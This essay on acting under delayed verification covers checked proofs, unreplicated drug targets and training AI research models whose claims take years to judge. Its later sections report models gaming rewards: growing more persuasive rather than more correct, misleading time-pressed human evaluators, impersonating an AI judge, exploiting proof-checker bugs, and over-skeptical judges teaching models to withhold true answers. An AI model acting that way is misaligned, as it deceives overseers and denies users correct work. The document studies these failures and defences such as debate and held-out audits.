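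For the computer-checked theorem, "now" means after people have checked the coded statement and run comparator and a current independent kernel. Whoever releases the code should pay for the computing and publish instructions for repeating the checks.

After that, any use that depends only on the theorem being true can begin, even if an error would have serious consequences. The missing explanation should have its own deadline. A mathematical society could, for example, pay a small team to write a readable proof and report after a year. If the team failed, the theorem would stay in use, but anything that requires understanding the proof would have to wait. The plan for reversing acceptance is mainly a precaution against kernel bugs. An archive would keep the code and rerun it whenever developers fix a bug that could have let a false proof through.

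In the earlier example, OpenAI's unformalized proof on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which depends on two other new papers, had about an 86 percent chance of being right. Mathematicians can immediately start checking it for errors and formalizing it in Lean. They can also prove theorems conditional on its result. They should not yet cite the result as established, and a hiring committee should not count it as a solved problem.

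A formal proof of the main theorem would remove the condition. Complete readings by specialists could too, but one or two would not be enough for every purpose. Suppose each specialist reads all three papers, finds a serious error half the time if there is one, and never reports a false alarm. If two independent readers find nothing, the chance that the result is right rises from 86 to 96 percent. If four find nothing, it reaches 99 percent. In the earlier example with a five-year wait, 96 percent would be enough for the funder, who needed 93, but not for the hospital, which needed 97.8.

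The developer that released the manuscript should pay for these readings, because it chose to publish a proof that others would have to check. It could give the money to a mathematical society, which would choose the readers. If nobody had finished a reading after a year, the society would mark the result as unchecked and funders would stop backing new projects that depend on it. If a reader found a fatal error, the list of conditional theorems would show whose work was affected.

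Suppose an AI system analyzes published data and reports that blocking a certain protein slows scarring in the lungs. A laboratory can immediately test this in cells, and a company can start looking for a molecule that blocks the protein. Neither should treat the report as established, since only 43 percent of positive effects in the cancer project replicated when judged by statistical significance.

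The company should therefore pay an independent laboratory to repeat the most important experiment, which might cost about $53,000, as each one did in the cancer project. Suppose developing a molecule and testing its safety in animals would cost $5 million, and the target has a 43 percent chance of being real. A reliable replication would have a 57 percent chance of saving the company that $5 million, for an average saving of about $2.85 million. But replications in the cancer project took nearly four years on average, so the company may not want to wait. It could run the replication alongside the chemistry, limit spending on the chemistry to $500,000 until the result arrives, and stop if there is still no result after two years.

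Even a successful replication would justify only more research. Volunteers should not take the drug until animal tests have given a reasonable idea of a safe dose, and doctors should not prescribe it outside trials until larger trials have shown that it helps patients. If a regulator allows early sale on a surrogate endpoint, the confirmatory trial should already be enrolling patients, and the approval should expire on a fixed date. After that date, patients who seem to be benefiting could stay on the drug, but the company could sell it to new patients only with a favorable result or an extension that it had justified publicly.

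## Training and supervising AI when the verdict comes years later

A drug company can limit its spending on an unconfirmed target until replication results arrive. An AI developer that trains a model to do research is less able to wait, because training needs a score for each output soon after the model produces it. Feedback is delayed when the verdict on an output arrives long after the developer has trained the model further or deployed it.

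When nobody knows the right answer, human reviewers or another AI model usually score the work. The developer then rewards the AI being trained based on an opinion about a claim whose truth will be known only later, if at all.

### What waiting costs a learner

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) works out how much delay harms learning in a simpler setting. A learner makes one choice per round, such as which advertisement to show, and gets feedback on it some rounds later. The learner's regret is the reward it would have earned by following the best fixed strategy throughout, minus the reward it actually earned. G is the largest number of choices awaiting feedback at once.

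- In a stochastic setting, each outcome is an independent draw from the same source. Delay then adds to the regret an amount roughly proportional to G.
- In an adversarial setting, outcomes can follow any pattern, including the least convenient one. Delay can then multiply the regret.

The multiplication comes from running G + 1 copies of the learner in turn. Each copy waits for feedback on one choice before making another, so it learns from only a fraction of the rounds. If regret normally grows like √n over n rounds, the total becomes (G + 1) × √(n/(G + 1)), which is √(G + 1) times as large as without delay. With G = 99 choices outstanding, regret is ten times as large. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, regret would be 1,000 without delay, about 1,100 in the stochastic setting and 10,000 in the adversarial one.

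These are upper limits. Earlier work had shown that, in the adversarial setting, a learner facing a fixed delay can't do better when it always finds out how every option would have done. Joulani and colleagues did not know whether this also holds when the feedback is less complete.

These formulas measure delay in choices still awaiting a verdict, not in years. A field that produces 100 papers a year and takes five years to judge each one has 500 awaiting a verdict. If AI raises output to 10,000 papers a year and judging still takes five years, 50,000 are waiting.

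The stochastic result, in which a fixed penalty matters less as the rounds go by, assumes that claims are independent draws from one source. A research model's claims are not, because they change as it trains. The theorems also assume that true feedback eventually arrives, but many papers will never be checked. The learner in the theorems learns only from real outcomes, whereas the developer keeps training the model on opinions while waiting for them. The theorems put no limit on what the model can learn wrongly during that time.

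### A judge that gets worse during training

Suppose a model makes 1,000 research claims, half of them true, and an AI judge accepts 95 percent of the true ones and, at first, 10 percent of the false ones. Training rewards whatever the judge accepts, and false claims become more persuasive until the judge accepts 40 percent of them.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 475 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
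| False claims accepted | 50 of 500 | 200 of 500 |
| All claims accepted | 525 | 675 |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 90% | 70% |

This looks like progress to the developer because the acceptance rate has risen from about 53 to 68 percent. The first late verdicts would reinforce this false impression, because they would cover claims from early in training and show a 90 percent success rate that the current model no longer has.

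In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 percent. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65 to 91 percent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the known solutions, the acceptance rate did not drift away from accuracy in this way.

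Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without writing out its reasoning. In a test where the model did reason, it started at about 84 percent correct, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only 9 points. The gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong. It could be larger in research, because a model is likely to be wrong more often on open questions than on school exercises.

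Adding judges did not solve the problem. Zhou required three models from different developers to agree, and they still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers after training, up from 44 percent before. Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's worked much better. The judge then accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers, compared with 72 percent when it had only been told to recompute the answer. But this works only if the judge can solve the problem, and it often can't solve an open research question.

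Human evaluators can be misled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which evaluators typically had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer from a language model. Training on human feedback did not make the model better at its tasks, but it raised the evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers by 24.1 percent on reading questions and 18.3 percent on programming problems. Referees normally spend more than ten minutes on a paper, though a growing backlog leaves them less time for each one.

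A judge can also be too skeptical. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a model trained on an AI judge's scores may refuse to give correct answers it knows, because the judge doubted answers of that kind. A jury of judges still passes on to the model the doubts its members share. A research model trained this way might stop reporting surprising results, including true ones.

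A developer can watch for both problems by paying for thorough checks on a random sample of claims and keeping the results out of training. In the example above, checking 100 accepted claims would turn up about 10 false ones early on and about 30 later, a difference too big to be chance. Checking rejected claims would reveal excessive skepticism. But this works only for claims that somebody can check soon, even if the check is expensive, so it doesn't help with a drug that needs a ten-year trial.

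### Rewards from a proof checker

In mathematics, a developer can avoid the wait by stating a theorem in Lean, having a model write the proof, and rewarding the model only if Lean accepts it. Lean can check a short proof in seconds, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the result.

Even a cruder automatic check can train a model better than an AI judge can. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style math problems. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 77.3 percent when the reward depended on matching a known final answer, and at 72.6 percent when a weaker AI judge gave the reward.

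Training reinforces anything that earns a reward, including tricks that fool the checker. People using AI have already found several bugs that let Lean's kernel accept false proofs, and a developer who rewards acceptance by one kernel may train a model to find more. Running comparator and a second kernel before giving the reward would make such bugs harder to exploit. People should also approve the theorem statements, because a model that writes its own could earn rewards for proving trivial ones.

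A proof checker gives a 17-million-line proof with no comments the same reward as a proof that people can follow. A developer that wants readable proofs has to score readability separately, and that score again depends on someone's opinion.

### Scoring each step

A developer can also score the steps of an argument instead of its outcome. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected human ratings of about 800,000 steps in solutions to math problems. They trained one scoring model on those ratings and another on whether final answers were correct, then used each to pick from many attempted solutions to the same problems. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for the model trained on outcomes.

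Step-by-step supervision is attractive for slow sciences because a reviewer can judge many steps long before anyone knows whether a finding will replicate. Reviewers of a registered report already do this when they check the sample size and the controls before the experiment starts.

But a step score is still a grader's judgment, and training can teach a model to make a bad step look routine. A study can also reach a false conclusion even when every step is sound, for example because of an unlucky sample.

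Laying out an argument in steps does not help by itself. When Kenton and colleagues had their model write its solutions in numbered steps of limited length, accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. The judge still scored the final answer, so the experiment tested the layout and not the effect of rewarding each step.

### Debate between models

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for a judge to supervise models more capable than itself. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and the judge decides which is right. They hoped that each model would expose the other's mistakes, leaving the judge only a narrow point to settle.

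*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. A critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step that uses a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program runs on a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number.

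A dishonest debater can defeat this by splitting an easy question into very hard smaller claims. The honest debater may know that one of them is false without being able to tell which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a new form of debate to prevent this:

1. The prover splits the main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability and argues that it is too high or too low.
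4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until a person can judge what remains.

If neither model can find the flaw in an argument, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the smaller claims, and the prover can't show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing power.

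The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover is guaranteed a way to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes to the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. Suppose an argument needs 50 independent claims to be true. If each has a 99 percent probability, the argument has a 61 percent chance of being right, but at 97 percent each the chance is only 22 percent. Long proofs are fragile in this way, though Lean can check them. A finding supported by several separate experiments is more stable.

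The July 2026 version of the paper reports that this theory's main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because of how it defined stability, and that three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

#### Does debate work in practice?

Kenton and colleagues also tried using debate to train a model. The model wrote a solution, a copy of it wrote a short critique, and a weaker model judged the result eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes it won, and the critic's was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, which closed about 45 percent of the gap between the AI judge alone and the answer check.

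Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak, although the reward kept rising. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained them. With a critic, accuracy held up. These later results matter more because a developer who has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so needs a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

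In early runs without a word limit, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic also learned to attack correct solutions even when told to confirm them, because its reward depended on winning.

Debate can help human judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people on little-known topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange between AI models, and chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, whereas a conversation with a single AI adviser left it at about 50 percent. When groups took a weighted vote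 after a debate, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent in one setting, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. All of these questions had known answers, and a person choosing at random would get half of them right. Debate seems useful for correcting misconceptions, but 58 percent accuracy is far too low to certify a research finding.

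The advantage may also shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Parts of a claim that can be tested soon

Many claims that take years to validate imply predictions that researchers can test quickly. If blocking a protein slows scarring in the lungs, it should reduce signs of scarring in cells within weeks and in mice within months. A developer could reward a model for getting those predictions right and wait for the trial in patients before treating the whole claim as true.

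A quick test may not predict the slow outcome. The drug REC-994 cut brain lesions in mice by about half, but the benefit did not hold up in people. A model rewarded for mouse results might learn to propose drugs that work only in mice, just as a model rewarded by a judge may learn to please the judge. Developers therefore need to set aside some late outcomes to test whether success on the quick tests still predicts success in patients.

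### Old questions with known answers

A developer can also test a system on questions that researchers have already settled. The system must not have seen the answers, so they have to be newer than its training data or deliberately left out of it. If the system answers 100 such questions and gets 90 right, the developer has some evidence of how far to trust it on similar new ones.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six AI models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, the models matched researchers' broad directions but did far worse on specific approaches. The test measures how well models anticipate other researchers. A proposal that matches a 2026 paper could still be wrong, since some of those papers may not replicate.

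It is also hard to tell what a model's training data included. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* questioned a figure that listed a December 2025 paper as memorized by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released two months before the paper.

The larger problem is that researchers must have settled the answers, but too recently for the model to have learned them. If a field takes five years to judge a claim, the developer needs a model whose training data stop five years ago, and training one specially is expensive. Using only questions that took researchers a year or less to settle is cheaper, but these are probably easier than questions that take ten years.

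### When the research is about AI safety

Delay is most dangerous when AI systems do AI safety research. A developer may rely on that research to decide whether to release a new model, but other researchers may need longer to judge it than the developer is willing to wait.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith asks whether people could evaluate AI-produced alignment research well enough to use it. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by checking its claims, or by looking at the authors' reputation and the quality of the peer review. For an AI system, judging the process means studying how it behaves on tasks that people can check, and perhaps what goes on inside it.

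Carlsmith then sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement has improved.
- In normal science, they rely on experiments and mathematics, although interpreting the results takes judgment.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue about the work when they have to evaluate it.

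Much alignment research is experimental and runs at the speed of computers, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about handing it to AI. The AI systems doing this work could then help improve methods for evaluating conceptual research, for example by testing different forms of debate on questions with known answers. But the overall argument that a model is safe is partly conceptual, and a serious mistake in it could do far more harm than a failed experiment.

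In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that normal science also depends on hard conceptual judgments. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would confirm both figures without revealing that one experiment had measured something else. Carlsmith replied that once an AI system suggests this explanation, researchers can probably test it. The reader answered that people can check a flaw that an AI system points out, but not its assurance that nothing is missing. This objection is strong because safety decisions often depend on nobody having overlooked anything.

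#### Hopeful and doubtful replies

The best evidence for Carlsmith's optimism is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship program. In the study, AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents had to describe a method before seeing its results, much as in a registered report, and a separate AI monitor rejected methods that used test data.

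For all ten problems, the top-ranked method improved the model's results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods that agents optimized for only one benchmark did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the AI, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

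Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more doubtful. Their paper, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), considers AI systems that are not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test to the model being tested.

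Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how developers will combine results. Suppose a model has an even chance of being safe, and it passes three tests. A safe model passes each test 90 percent of the time, and an unsafe one 30 percent. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is safe rises to 96 percent. If they share an assumption, so that any model that passes one passes all three, the chance rises to only 75 percent. AI-produced studies are especially likely to share assumptions, because copies of the same model may have designed them all.

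Scientists normally correct many such mistakes when later experiments fail. But an AI developer may discover a mistake about safety only after releasing a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want to test AI researchers on completed projects whose results the models have not seen, and see whether non-experts can use AI to reach the right conclusions.

These two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues chose problems with good benchmarks partly to avoid the errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The papers disagree mainly over how much of a safety decision benchmarks can settle.

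#### What developers say they do

In their published accounts, developers still give people an important role. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI systems search for methods, and people refine the results. Kenton and colleagues, nearly all at Google DeepMind, call their debate results an encouraging early step and say the most critical open question is whether debate works where nobody can check the answer. Bowkis and colleagues note that staff surveys can also inform a safety assessment, citing Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

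Anthropic has also tested whether models can judge safety research, using a benchmark called TASTE that contains 92 comparisons between two research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the benchmark's answers about which proposal was better 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Researchers needed some work to reach that figure, because their first opinions matched those of their colleagues only 53 percent of the time. A developer may never get a reliable verdict to train on for questions like these.

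#### Research skill and trust

AI systems are improving quickly at research tasks that have clear scores. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight problems in AI research. It measured how much computing power a model's experiments needed to match the best human score on each problem, which at least two of 24 experts had attempted. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and about every three months after that.

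TasteVal gives the model a problem and a score to improve, so it doesn't test whether the model chooses important problems or reports honestly when there is no score. A more skilled model should make more true claims, but it may also make false ones more convincing. In the earlier example, the share of false claims the judge accepted rose from 10 to 40 percent. The share of the model's claims that are true would have to rise from 50 to 80 percent to keep accepted claims as reliable as they were at first.

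A developer can still use some AI-produced safety research immediately. If an AI system finds a training method that reduces deception on hidden tests, the developer can try it on the next model, measure the effect and go back to the old version if necessary. An AI-written argument that the next model is safe to release needs much more scrutiny, because a release can be hard to reverse. If the developer has to decide before outside researchers have judged the argument, it can release the model to a small group first and pay outsiders to look for assumptions that the different pieces of evidence all depend on.
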